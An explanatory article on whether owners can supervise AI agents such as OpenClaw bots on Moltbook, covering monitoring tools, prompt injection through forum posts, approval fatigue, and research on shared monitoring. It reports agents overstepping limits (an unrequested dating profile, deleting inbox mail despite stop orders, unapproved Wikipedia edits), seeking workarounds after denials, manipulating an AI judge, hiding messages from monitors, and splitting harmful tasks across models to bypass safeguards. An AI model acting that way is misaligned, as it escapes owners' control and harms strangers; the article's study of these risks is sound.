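# Whether owners can monitor and supervise AI agents on open social platforms

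## How an agent acts on a platform its owner does not run

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that plans and takes actions, such as running code or posting a message, over many steps. In early 2026, many people began running such agents on their own computers as personal assistants. Some of these agents also post and comment on websites, where they exchange messages with strangers' agents. An open platform is a site where agents with many unrelated owners can act and that no single agent developer controls. The best known is Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened on January 28, 2026.

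The owner of an agent is the person who sets it up and can change its instructions, limit its permissions or shut it down. The owner does not run the platform and usually did not make the model. Whether the owner can know what the agent is doing, understand it and stop it in time therefore depends a good deal on who has which records and controls.

### Who can see and change what

Besides the owner there are three other parties. The model provider is the company or project that supplies the language model. The platform is the site, together with the company behind it. Then there are the other agents on the site, each with an owner of its own. (Where a company runs many agents, the people who run them from day to day are called operators. At home the owner and the operator are usually the same person.)

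| Party | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The agent's instructions, memory and session records, and its public posts | Its instructions, permissions and schedule, and whether it runs at all |
| Model provider | The text that goes into the model and the text that comes out, if the model runs on the provider's servers | The model itself, and the owner's access to it |
| Platform | Every post, comment and vote on its own site, with the time and the account | What stays up, which accounts may post, and the rules of the site |
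| Other people's agents | Whatever the agent publishes or sends to them | The text that the agent reads next |

No single party can see everything involved in an agent's activity. The owner has a record of what the agent sent and received, but cannot see who or what is behind the accounts that replied. The platform has both sides of every conversation, but cannot see the instructions that led to a post or what the agent did elsewhere. A model provider may receive more context than the platform, since the text sent to the model can include both the agent's instructions and the thread it has just read. If the owner runs a small model at home, however, no provider sees anything.

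The stranger's agent in the last row of the table cannot change the owner's settings, but in one respect it has the strongest position, because it can write text that the owner's agent will read, and what an agent reads affects what it does next. Prompt injection is text placed where an agent will read it and worded so that the agent takes it as an instruction.

### One agent, from installation to memory

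Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025 under another name. OpenClaw runs on the owner's computer and usually sends text to a model hosted elsewhere, such as Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's GPT models. It then carries out the actions specified in the model's reply. The owner talks to the agent through a messaging app such as Telegram or Signal.

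Setting up an OpenClaw agent takes about five minutes, according to OpenClaw's *Getting started*, if the owner already has a login to a coding assistant such as Claude Code or a key from a model provider. By the end, a process called the Gateway is running, which manages the agent's schedule. According to OpenClaw's *Onboarding (CLI)*, the setup program checks the connection to the model with a real request, then gives the owner the option to keep OpenClaw running in the background. If the owner agrees, the agent can act while nobody is at the keyboard.

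The agent works in its own folder, the workspace. It has tools to read, write and edit files and to run commands, unless the owner's tool policy removes them. A sandbox can isolate those commands from the rest of the machine, but as of version 2.0 in August 2026 the owner has to turn it on.

This agent differs from another owner's mostly in a few plain-text files in its workspace, called its instruction files. According to OpenClaw's *Agent runtime*, AGENTS.md holds the operating instructions, SOUL.md the persona, tone and boundaries, IDENTITY.md the name, USER.md a profile of the owner, and MEMORY.md the long-term notes. The agent can rewrite some of these files, and edits take effect without any further technical step. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from an academic research group, says there is no compilation step and no deployment, "just markdown files that shape behavior."

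OpenClaw has changed how it loads these files. According to its *System prompt* documentation in May 2026, all of them went into the model's context window (the text the model works from) on every turn, or round of the agent's work. According to the August documentation, OpenClaw inserts them on the first turn of each new session. In Bau Lab's account, only AGENTS.md and a file of notes on tools load automatically, and AGENTS.md then directs the agent to read the rest. Under the August design, if an owner edits a file to correct an agent, the correction may not take effect until a new session starts.

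Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a message, an OpenClaw agent has a heartbeat, a timer that wakes it at set intervals to look for something to do without a human command. As of October 2026, OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* gives the default interval as 30 minutes, or one hour with some kinds of Anthropic login, so by default the agent wakes at most 48 times a day. Each time, it runs a full turn and can use its tools as if the owner had just written to it.

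A short checklist determines what the agent does when it wakes. Through July 2026 this was a workspace file, HEARTBEAT.md, and OpenClaw suggested entries such as a quick scan of inboxes for anything urgent. Since the August release the checklist has been kept in a database, and the program no longer reads the old file, according to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*. The default prompt, now narrower, tells the agent to follow the checklist if there is one and not to revive old tasks from earlier chats. A newly installed agent will therefore not visit a forum on its own heartbeat unless someone adds the forum to the checklist. That need not be the owner, because the agent can replace the whole checklist during a heartbeat, and the new text governs every later waking until someone changes it again.

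Regular visits can also run as scheduled jobs, which OpenClaw calls automations. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* lists five kinds of trigger: a single point in time, a fixed interval, a calendar rule, the end of a command OpenClaw is watching, and new lines of output from a program that keeps running. For some recurring jobs, the agent may propose when to check next, within bounds the owner sets. Jobs leave a better trail than heartbeats because, according to OpenClaw's comparison of the two, automations always create a task record and heartbeats never do. The result of a job can still go unseen. OpenClaw's *Automations* says the scheduler can deliver output to a chat channel, to a webhook (an address at which another program receives it) or nowhere. That November 2026 page also points owners to instructions for moving their periodic checks from heartbeats to ordinary jobs, so the 30-minute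 heartbeat may stop being the usual arrangement.

Suppose the checklist includes Moltbook and the timer fires at three in the morning. Without opening a browser, the agent runs a terminal command that sends a request to Moltbook's programming interface, which lets software read from and write to the site. The request contains the text of the post and the key that identifies the agent's account. Once Moltbook accepts it, the post is public. OpenClaw has approval settings that can hold back certain actions, but an owner who has not set them up gets no draft to review.

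When the agent wakes again later, it requests the thread again and receives the replies as text. These replies, written by other people's agents, enter the same context as the owner's instructions, and often the owner's private conversation as well, since heartbeats run by default in the agent's main session with its full history. An owner can give each heartbeat a fresh session instead. OpenClaw presents that option chiefly as a way to save money, because it cuts a run from roughly 100,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) to between 2,000 and 5,000. It also keeps the owner's chats out of a turn in which the agent is reading strangers' posts.

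Finally, the agent may write something down. A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the model remembers only what is saved to disk, and "there is no hidden state." The agent writes observations into a dated daily note. Before OpenClaw shortens a long conversation, it runs a silent turn that reminds the agent to save whatever is important. A background process named dreaming, on by default, later promotes selected notes into MEMORY.md, which loads at the start of future sessions. A remark from a stranger's agent could therefore, in principle, still affect what the owner's agent does days later.

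OpenClaw tracks where remembered material came from and keeps anything it has classed as untrusted from being promoted to long-term memory. It is unclear how well this works on a busy forum, since an agent can restate what it has read in its own words. Owners can open and read the memory files because they are plain text. However, according to the documentation, memory can record that an action needs approval without enforcing it. The documentation refers owners to approval settings and sandboxing for hard controls.

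The owner may well have seen none of this by morning. When a heartbeat turns up nothing that needs attention, the agent replies with a fixed marker, NO_REPLY, and OpenClaw drops the message. An older marker, HEARTBEAT_OK, still works, and with it OpenClaw also discards up to 300 characters of whatever else the agent wrote in that reply. The web chat hides these exchanges from its history. In July 2026, OpenClaw by default sent no heartbeat messages, not even alerts, to any outside channel. By October the default was to send alerts to the owner's direct messages, which is an improvement.

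This design is sensible because it spares owners 48 messages a day saying that all is well, and an owner who wants those messages can switch them on. The session transcript on the owner's machine can also still contain the hidden turns. But an owner normally hears nothing from a working agent, and that silence can have several causes. Nothing may have happened, or the agent may have posted six comments that the model judged not worth reporting. The waking may have fallen outside the hours the owner allows, or OpenClaw may have skipped it because the agent was busy. In its advice on writing automatic checks, OpenClaw cautions that a watcher that goes quiet when its check fails "looks healthy while broken." The same caution applies to the agent as a whole, with the added difficulty that the model whose conduct is in question also decides what the owner should hear.

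### Moltbook and the other places where agents act

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook the same week OpenClaw took its present name. It looks like an ordinary discussion forum, with threads sorted into topic groups called submolts. Its rules allow only agents to post, comment and vote, while humans may only watch. An owner claims an agent by publishing a post on X, which ties the account to a person. In February 2026 Moltbook added a test that works like a reverse CAPTCHA. Before a post goes through, the account must solve a math puzzle about lobsters, written in garbled text, faster than a person could comfortably read it. A human can get around this by giving the puzzle to a language model. Since the first week, people have disputed how much of what appears on Moltbook is the agents' own doing.

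Meta bought the site on March 10, 2026, for an undisclosed sum and brought the Moltbook team into its Superintelligence Labs division. The forum is still active. In June 2026 it listed about 2.9 million registered agents, about 207,000 of them "human-verified."

Moltbook is unusual because it was made for agents. Elsewhere, agents act among people. They submit code on GitHub, talk in Discord channels, edit wikis and hold accounts on ordinary social networks. An owner may not know which sites their agent uses. In February 2026, the computer science student Jack Luo told reporters that he had set up an OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and to connect to platforms for agents, such as Moltbook. He later discovered that it had made him a profile on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site, and was screening potential matches. Luo had not explicitly told it to do this, and he said the profile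 did not reflect him authentically.

Luo at least had some technical training. An OpenClaw maintainer warned in January 2026 that the project is too dangerous for anyone who does not understand how to use a command line. Later that year, large companies released agents for people without that skill, including Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots.

### Monitoring and supervision

Monitoring is collecting and reading information about what an agent does. People often use "supervision" to mean the same thing, but it also requires the ability and readiness to correct or stop the agent in time. An owner who thoroughly monitors an agent by reading every transcript on Sunday evening is hardly supervising it, because they would learn of damage done on Tuesday too late to prevent it.

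Supervision in this sense requires four things, and an owner can have any one of them without the others.

The owner, or someone acting for the owner, has to see what the agent does. For a single OpenClaw agent, most of the record of what it does is on the owner's disk, in transcripts, job histories and memory files. But the record is scattered, and the default display leaves out uneventful turns. The owner also knows nothing about the other accounts in a conversation beyond what they publish.

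A record of an agent's actions is of little use to an owner who cannot understand it. Even a complete record can be too long or too fast to follow, and a list of actions does not explain why the agent took them. In July 2026, OpenClaw let owners receive the model's written reasoning with its heartbeat messages, but advised against this in group chats because it could leak internal details. According to the October documentation, this reasoning stays internal.

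The owner also needs a way to intervene in time. Whoever owns the computer can switch it off, but the other controls are less simple. A message sent while the agent is working reaches it mid-run, and OpenClaw then skips any tool calls that are still waiting. It does not stop a tool that is already running or undo a post that has already been published. Setting the heartbeat interval to zero stops the regular timer, but certain events, such as the end of a background command, can still wake the agent for a turn. A heartbeat turn normally lasts ten minutes at most, whereas work that resumes after a background command can by default continue for 48 hours. The platform can remove a post afterward, but not from the memory files of agents that have already read it.

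Lastly, someone must be accountable for the agent. Others must be able to find this person, who must have a duty to act on warnings and face some consequence for ignoring them. Without such a person, even an excellent record may go unread, and strangers have nobody to complain to. In theory, Moltbook's claim procedure should supply one for each agent. In the site's first days, an unsecured database exposed records showing about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million agents.

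## The case that owners can supervise their agents

One argument is that owners should supervise their agents because they are able to. An owner writes the agent's instructions, grants its permissions, pays for its model and can switch it off.

Nobody else has all four. Platforms and model providers can block an agent, but only the owner can correct it. Moltbook can suspend an account, but the agent keeps running on the owner's computer with the same instructions. If a model provider refuses to serve the agent, the owner can connect a different model.

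The owner also knows what the agent is for, and so can recognize when it goes beyond its task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that an agent can do this while staying within its permissions. If an agent offers a stranger free help with a spreadsheet, Moltbook cannot tell whether the owner wanted that, but the owner can tell immediately. Leaving supervision to owners also divides the work, since a platform would have to judge hundreds of thousands of agents, while an owner may have only one.

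On this view, owners have the duty to supervise their agents because they have the means to do so, and anyone who does not want that duty can leave the agent switched off. One objection is that an owner may have power over an agent but be unable to use it in time. Defenders can reply that the owner also decides how often the agent runs and what it may do without approval, so if it acts too fast to follow, the owner has set it up badly.

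### Who holds this view

Moltbook revised its terms of use a few days after Meta bought it in March 2026, and users are now solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do, according to Digital Today's *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*. The first warning in *A Social Network for AI Agents*, a note on Moltbook by the law firm AMLEGALS, is "You own what your AI bot says." *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, a Casualty Actuarial Society article, treats agents as tools and states that "their actions are attributed to their owners."

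OpenClaw's developers hold a practical version of this view. In their security guidance, they assume that each installation has one trusted operator and advise that person to "start with the smallest access that still works." They add in their security roadmap that a powerful agent does not have to be "blind, unbounded, or impossible to audit."

Moltbook and OpenClaw both have an interest in this answer because it puts the burden on their users. The legal claim also establishes only who is responsible for the damage, and the law can hold people responsible even if they had no real chance to prevent it. Whether owners have that chance depends on their tools.

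### The owner's tools and what they cost

The fullest official guide is *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) that draws on the experience of companies such as Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. It argues that owners have to trade safety against helpfulness, and should do so deliberately rather than by overlooking a default setting.

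Separate accounts and a separate machine limit what an agent can reach if a stranger's post compromises it. By default, an OpenClaw agent has the privileges of the user account that installed it, so it can open any file that person can open, including stored login credentials. IMDA therefore advises owners to run OpenClaw on a dedicated device or a separate cloud machine. It warns that a container, which isolates a program but shares the core of the operating system, may not be enough by itself. OpenClaw also suggests giving the agent its own browser profile and phone number.

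However, isolation does not control what the agent publishes, and it cuts off access to the owner's mail, files and calendar, which is much of what people want from a personal assistant. An owner can instead run a private agent with this access and a public one without it, but then has two agents to look after.

Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do on whatever machine it runs on. OpenClaw publishes a sample configuration for a public-facing agent. The agent runs in a sandbox and can send messages through services such as Slack and Discord, but it cannot read files, run commands, use a browser or schedule jobs. Such an agent can do little damage to the computer, but it also cannot run the terminal command that agents usually use to post on Moltbook. An owner who wants a Moltbook agent has to restore some of its ability to run commands.

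IMDA recommends sending all of an agent's outgoing connections through a proxy, an intermediary program that controls which services the agent may contact and how often. An owner could then allow only Moltbook and the model provider. The agent would lose the ability to look things up on the web, and it could still post something foolish on Moltbook. Denying an agent permission may also not stop it, because according to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for another path after a user turns down a request.

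Of these tools, only approval before publication lets the owner stop a particular bad post. OpenClaw ran commands without approval prompts by default, which its May 2026 guidance described as intentional. IMDA recommends approval for irreversible actions and for messages sent on an organization's behalf. It wants software to enforce these approvals where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its prompt.

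Approving each action takes the owner's attention. An agent that wakes 48 times a day and comments on three posts each time would send its owner 144 drafts a day. People who face many such requests start to approve them without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic identify it as a core vulnerability, and concludes that approving each action is "already showing strain."

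Standing rules might let owners decide once in advance instead of reviewing each action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved or refused each action themselves, some had a model review the actions, and some set rules of "allow," "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

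The rules did worst, blocking 20 percentage points less of the overreach than case-by-case approval and 14.5 points less than the model. This was because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then said yes when the agent asked. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

Judging from Yan's numbers, about 60 percent of the overreach got through under standing rules, and about 40 percent got through even when people judged every action separately. That is a poor result for a day with only 18 decisions, although participants in a simulation had less to lose than real owners do.

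Owners often turn off permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking permission, and in 31 the prompt gave the user no useful information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine and does not show what the script will do. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, says commercial agents offer users a choice between many prompts and an automatic reviewer that they may have little or no control over.

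Approval can still be useful despite these problems. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a person's attention as limited and argues that the safest policy is to request approval for fewer actions than the maximum, because each extra request makes careless approval more likely. A Moltbook agent, for example, might ask before joining a new site or mentioning its owner, but post ordinary comments without asking.

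Owners can limit how much an agent does before someone checks on it by restricting its running time and spending. IMDA advises against leaving an agent unsupervised for long periods, especially if it can run commands or use accounts, and suggests running it for limited periods. A spending cap has a similar effect, because the owner pays for the model time used in every turn. But a cap won't prevent a single damaging post, which costs almost nothing, and an assistant that works only while its owner is watching doesn't save the owner much time.

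Activity logs let the owner find out what happened. Besides the session transcripts, OpenClaw keeps a general log. By default this log is in a temporary folder that the computer clears at each restart, so IMDA tells owners to move it. IMDA also wants the logs and the off switch kept where the agent cannot alter them, but on an ordinary home installation the agent has the owner's file privileges and can alter both. The law firm Simmons & Simmons warns legal teams in *Moltbook & OpenClaw* that logs and agents' memories may be incomplete. Logging does little to reduce an agent's usefulness, but logs can contain private messages and pasted passwords, and they help only if the owner or an automated monitor reads them.

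Shutdown is the most dependable tool. OpenClaw's emergency instructions are to quit the program or end its process, then replace the agent's keys and passwords and review the transcripts. Telling the agent to stop in chat is less reliable. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told her agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Restarting the agent may not be enough either, because planted instructions can survive in its memory. IMDA recommends rebuilding a compromised machine from a clean copy. Shutdown also halts the agent's useful work, and the owner must first notice that something is wrong.

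### How far written rules change behavior

Most of these tools take some technical effort. Writing instructions for the agent in a text file is much easier. OpenClaw itself calls such instructions "soft guidance only," and a field study gives some idea of how closely agents follow them.

Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. One control agent had OpenClaw's default files and ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the other 12, four had a different personality file, four ran on a different model, and four had extra operating rules. Two of the agents with extra rules had full autonomy, and two had orders to be cautious. In each pair, one agent kept its memory and the other did not.

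In every session, all 13 agents followed the same checklist: answer replies, read the 25 newest posts, comment on three, and write a post of their own if they had something to say. The researchers did not let the agents edit their own personality files, to prevent the kind of drift associated with MJ Rathbun, an agent that had published an attack on a programmer. They then measured the length of what each agent wrote, its use of questions, hedges and phrases such as "however" or "I disagree," and the number of Moltbook communities it took part in.

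| Agent | What differed from the control | Words per post or comment | Disagreement phrases per 100 sentences | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | 92 | 11 | 8 |
| Oracle | Personality: speaks rarely | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Explainer | Personality: explains fully | 261 | 11 | 9 |
| Contrarian | Personality: challenges consensus | 122 | 33 | 7 |
| Mirror | Personality: adapts to others | 84 | 8 | 4 |
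| Opus 4.7 | Model | 216 | 16 | 5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Model | 191 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT 5.4 | Model | 96 | 15 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Model | 144 | 14 | 6 |
| Maverick | Rules: full autonomy, memory | 89 | 6 | 8 |
| Drifter | Rules: full autonomy, no memory | 66 | 6 | 5 |
| Sentinel | Rules: cautious, memory | 85 | 5 | 4 |
| Ghost | Rules: cautious, no memory | 93 | 7 | 11 |

Owners can evidently get the tone they want by describing it in an agent's personality file. The agent told to speak in single precise sentences averaged nine words, and the one told to argue used three times as many disagreement phrases as the control.

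The cautious rules are the better test of supervision, and their results are much less reassuring. Ghost's instructions were to prefer short responses, avoid joining new communities without careful consideration, and stay out when in doubt. It wrote slightly longer messages than the control and took part in 11 communities, more than any other agent in the study. Wilson and colleagues suggest that an agent without memory forms no attachment to particular communities, but Drifter also had no memory and took part in only five.

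The difference may be due to chance, because each condition had only one agent. The checklist also conflicted with the rules, since under it every agent had to comment on three posts per session, including the two agents instructed to hold back. Wilson and colleagues do not report how often each agent posted, which cautious rules should change most. They also did not measure whether any agent broke a rule, leaked something or obeyed an instruction in a stranger's post.

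OpenClaw's default operating file tells agents to ask before posting publicly, but this rule visibly failed to act as a barrier. The control agent had the file and posted all week, and the study doesn't describe anyone approving anything. The agent may reasonably have taken the researchers' standing order to "engage" as permission. An owner who adds Moltbook to an agent's checklist gives it much the same order, so the "ask first" rule offers that owner little protection.

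Larger studies of Moltbook also find that owners influence their agents, but do not show that owners control them. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) compares 10,659 agents with their owners' accounts on X and finds that agents resemble their own owners more than they resemble random users. Some of this resemblance may come from deliberate instructions, and some from everyday use, as agents unintentionally pick up their owners' language and interests. *MoltNet* (2026) follows 148,000 agents over a month and finds that they match their declared personas only weakly, and less so the more they interact. The field study ran for a week with strongly drawn characters and locked personality files, so it would probably have missed much of this decline.

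Some owners do keep correcting their agents. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 Moltbook owners and surveyed 53 to learn why a minority of agents keep producing varied posts while most become repetitive. Owners of the more varied agents gave them a wider range of material and revised it when the posts became less varied. How often owners intervened did not by itself distinguish the two groups. Owners of the repetitive agents had also noticed the repetition but cared less about it. This is decent evidence that an attentive owner can steer an agent over weeks. However, the 11 interviewees were enthusiasts, most of them with technical jobs, and they were trying to make their agents interesting rather than safe.

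### Fourteen agents at a dinner party

A small experiment in New York relied more on limits than on persuasion. In September 2026, 22 technology founders and investors had dinner at a Manhattan restaurant while 14 of their agents met in an online chatroom. The organizer, the venture capital investor Dorothy Chang, worried that the agents might say inappropriate things, band together to do something nefarious or crash the site by posting too much. According to The Indian Express, she gave the agents 30 minutes, banned links and let them share only information their humans had cleared.

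Nothing bad happened, and the agents accomplished little. Chang's agent asked the others to introduce themselves, request a favor and offer one, and some of them misunderstood. One complained that agents still depend on email. Another challenged the others to name a decision they could make without their humans. Infobae's *Mientras 22 empresarios cenaban en Nueva York* (2026) notes that the conversation produced no operational decisions. One guest said that the agents had not achieved anything, but that it was fascinating to watch them try.

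The limits were sensible. The ban on links blocked a common way of leading an agent to hostile instructions, and the time limit kept the conversation short enough for people to read in full. Chang read parts of it aloud at the table, so several owners heard what was happening as it happened.

An owner whose agent uses Moltbook has almost none of these advantages. The forum does not close after half an hour, and its members are not the guests of one host. Many of its posts are also hostile. In *When Agents Talk* (2026), security researchers at 10a Labs used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from Moltbook's first 17 days, and it marked 18.28 percent as harmful. Most of those were manipulative or abusive in tone, a category the researchers think may be too broad. But 1.48 percent of all posts were plainly malicious, such as attempts to steal credentials or get agents to run commands.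 If these were spread evenly, an agent that read the 25 newest posts on each visit would see one about every third visit.

The dinner is also weaker evidence about owners' control than it first appears. The owners chose what their agents could reveal, but Chang set the length of the meeting and the rules for everyone in it. Her role was like Moltbook's on its own site. An owner can forbid their own agent to post links but cannot stop other people's agents from posting links for it to read.

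## The case that owners cannot, and the two remedies proposed

Some people accept that owners have all these powers but doubt that owners can supervise agents effectively. Their doubt rests on three premises. Agents act too quickly and too often for people to read everything they do. An owner sees only one agent and may miss harm that several agents cause together. And because the harm often falls on strangers, an owner has little reason to watch for it. People who accept these premises disagree about the remedy. Some want other parties to share the monitoring, while others want to keep agents off open platforms or want developers not to build the most autonomous kind at all.

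### Why an owner's supervision may fail

If an OpenClaw agent wakes on the default timer and reads the 25 newest Moltbook posts each time, it reads up to 1,200 posts a day. To understand its comments, its owner would have to read many of those posts too. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues warn that an agent working without a human in the loop can take several consequential actions in quick succession before anyone notices. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a law article, goes further, saying that agents work at a speed and scale that "defy traditional monitoring mechanisms."

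The same article points out that developers can design agents to record everything they do, which in some ways makes them easier to inspect than people who act on someone's behalf. But a record is little help in stopping a heartbeat turn that lasts ten minutes at most.

Even an owner who reads everything may miss harm that arises between agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts such failures into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in each other's way. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where they should compete, for example by keeping prices high. Hammond and colleagues argue that small faults, tolerable in one agent, can add up across many, and that inspecting a single agent would not reveal this.

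One experiment used two language models, a capable one with strict safeguards and a weaker one whose safeguards had been broken. Working alone, each produced vulnerable computer code less than 3% of the time. The success rate was 43% when the work was split so that each model got the parts it could do and would not refuse. But one party ran both models and divided the work on purpose. The experiment therefore shows that people can spread a harmful task over several harmless-looking records, but not whether strangers' agents would do so unprompted.

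The premise about incentives would hold even if owners could read everything. Economists speak of a principal-agent problem when one person (the principal) has work done by another (the agent, here meaning a human representative) and cannot see everything the agent does. Principals usually respond by checking the work, because they bear the loss if it is bad. Employers review their staff, for example, and shareholders pay for audits. The owner of an AI agent is also a principal, and will probably check for lost files, leaked passwords and large bills.

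But much of the harm an agent does on an open platform falls on people other than its owner. Harm to people who had no part in a decision is called an externality. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an owner spends an hour a week reading her agent's posts and values that hour at $20. The reading prevents $5 of harm to her and $60 of harm to other people. It benefits everyone taken together, but the owner loses $15, so she stops. Nobody else can easily tell that she has stopped, which makes this a principal-agent problem of its own, with the public as the principal and the owner as the one who neglects the work.

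In March 2026, an agent called TomWikiAssist, run by the technology executive Bryan Jacobs, wrote Wikipedia articles without the approval that the site requires for automated editing. According to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026), the agent said that it had chosen the topics itself and that no human had reviewed its edits in advance. Volunteers checked the edits instead and blocked the agent. Gizmodo reported that Jacobs called the ban an "overreaction."

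The standard remedy for an externality is to make whoever causes it pay. Hammond and colleagues see two difficulties. First, liability often depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care, and there is little case law on what an owner or developer should expect of an agent. If neither could have foreseen the harm, neither may be liable. Second, when several agents contributed to the harm, a court has to divide the blame. Existing doctrines, such as holding each party liable for the whole loss, could help with this once it is clear who is responsible for each agent.

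The incentive argument is much stronger for harms to other people, such as spam, wasted volunteer time and attacks on their reputations, than for harms to the owner. An owner whose agent follows a planted instruction may lose their own passwords, so they have a strong reason to guard against that.

### Shared monitoring

Chan and colleagues examine three kinds of measure for providing what they call visibility, meaning information about who uses agents, and where, why and how. They look first to the deployer, the company that runs an agent or its underlying model as a service, because it already has the inputs and outputs.

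An agent identifier is a label attached to an agent's posts or requests. It shows that an agent is involved and perhaps which one, and it can include other details, such as who is responsible.

Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity as it happens. Because the software must flag problems immediately, it works best for clear rules, such as a ban on leaking personal data or a cap on use. It can also combine information about several agents, for example to detect when their requests together would overload a server. The deployer could hold a suspicious action until the user confirms it, much as a bank holds a suspicious payment. The deployer doesn't need to store the activity it monitors to do any of this.

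Activity logs keep a record of what an agent did, so they can help investigate harm that builds up slowly. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens and hires job candidates over a long period. Any bias might become apparent only when someone compares hiring across many companies, so investigators may need the logs long after the agent has stopped running.

These measures handle speed well, since software can read as fast as agents write. They also help with harm between agents, at least where one company serves many of them. They do less about incentives, because a model provider also loses little when a customer's agent annoys a stranger. Hammond and colleagues expect companies to build shared tools that make agents more useful, such as communication protocols, but to underinvest in monitoring and incident reporting. They think this may justify government support.

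Agents that people run themselves are harder to cover. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies that rent out computing power could look for large deployments, and that websites and other services could refuse agents that lack an identifier. Looking for large deployments would miss an OpenClaw agent on a home computer. Refusing agents without identifiers could work on Moltbook, which decides who may post. But on sites meant for people, an agent can avoid the official interface and use the website as a person would.

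### Monitoring as surveillance

Chan and colleagues themselves raise the obvious objection that watching agents means watching their owners. If people hand more of their lives to agents, information about the agents may amount to information about the people. It may even be easier to collect, because it all passes through a few companies. A handful of firms dominате the market for computing power, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society.

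They also worry that certified companies would gain power. If useful services accepted only those companies' agents, people would have to use one, even if they disliked the company's logging practices or the agent suited them badly. Someone who needs an agent that works in a less common language might find that no certified company offers one.

They suggest two protections, collecting no more information than the risk justifies and limiting who can see it. A regulator might get only totals, or records without names, and would have to show a compelling need before learning who someone is. They would also prioritize business uses and dangerous activities over personal ones, and they favor voluntary standards as a way to find out what works. They do not ask anyone to adopt the measures immediately. They add that people harmed by agents may lack the power to do anything about it even when the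 information exists.

By these standards, an ordinary Moltbook agent would get light monitoring at most, because it is personal and mostly low-risk. That is reasonable for privacy, but much of the petty harm to strangers would continue.

Agents may also evade monitoring. Hammond and colleagues note that agents can hide messages inside innocent-looking text. They also tested whether a model would try to manipulate another model that judged its work. They trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, on 120 invented documents that mentioned how planted instructions can manipulate language models, then told it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. It tried to manipulate the score in 4% of cases when told that a language model would do the scoring, and never when told that humans would. The model was small and had read about the trick beforehand, so the 4% rate is weak evidence about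 today's agents. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an automated monitor is safe from manipulation by the agents it checks.

### What exists two years later

The best account of progress since 2024 is *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that one organization governs, agents of several organizations under agreed rules, and agents in open environments where nobody is in charge. Owners can apply fewer of the necessary controls in the second setting than in the first, and the fewest in the third.

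Payment companies have moved fastest. Mastercard's Agent Pay started in Australia in January 2026 and lets the merchant and both banks recognize that an agent made a purchase for the cardholder. Visa and Stripe have launched similar systems. Technical standards also let agents identify themselves to websites, and researchers at MIT are working on a shared registry with reputation scores.

Payments probably came first because banks and card companies lose money to fraud and want to know who or what is buying. Nobody has a comparable stake in knowing who or what wrote a forum comment.

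Most of what Chan and colleagues described is still missing for agents in the open. They pointed to Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free security certificates to websites, as a model for certifying agents. According to Reid and colleagues, the standards for such credentials are now mature, but no widely trusted body issues them, and no one has taken on the job of setting up such a body. Agents that people host themselves are the worst served, because a commercial platform has no reason to vouch for agents it does not control.

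No one can monitor the whole population of agents either. Inside one company's system or on a shared marketplace, an operator sits between the agents and can map which ones influence which, but the open web has no such operator. Reid and colleagues also find no arrangement for stopping a failure that spreads across several platforms. It is unclear whether a company that halted everything would have legal protection for the disruption it caused.

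This gap is narrower on Moltbook, where Meta does sit between the agents and could monitor all of their exchanges on the site.

In the meantime, Reid and colleagues advise organizations to treat every unfamiliar agent as untrusted, set hard limits on how fast their own agents can act and spend, and decide in advance when to withdraw. This advice is sensible, but it gives much of the work back to the owner.

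### Keeping agents out

Some researchers think such agents should not be built, which would remove the need to monitor them. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) grade AI systems on five levels by how much the model decides. At the lowest level, the program only displays the model's output. At higher levels, the model chooses between paths in the program, then picks tools and their inputs, then decides whether to take another step. Systems at the top level are fully autonomous, meaning that they are "capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints."

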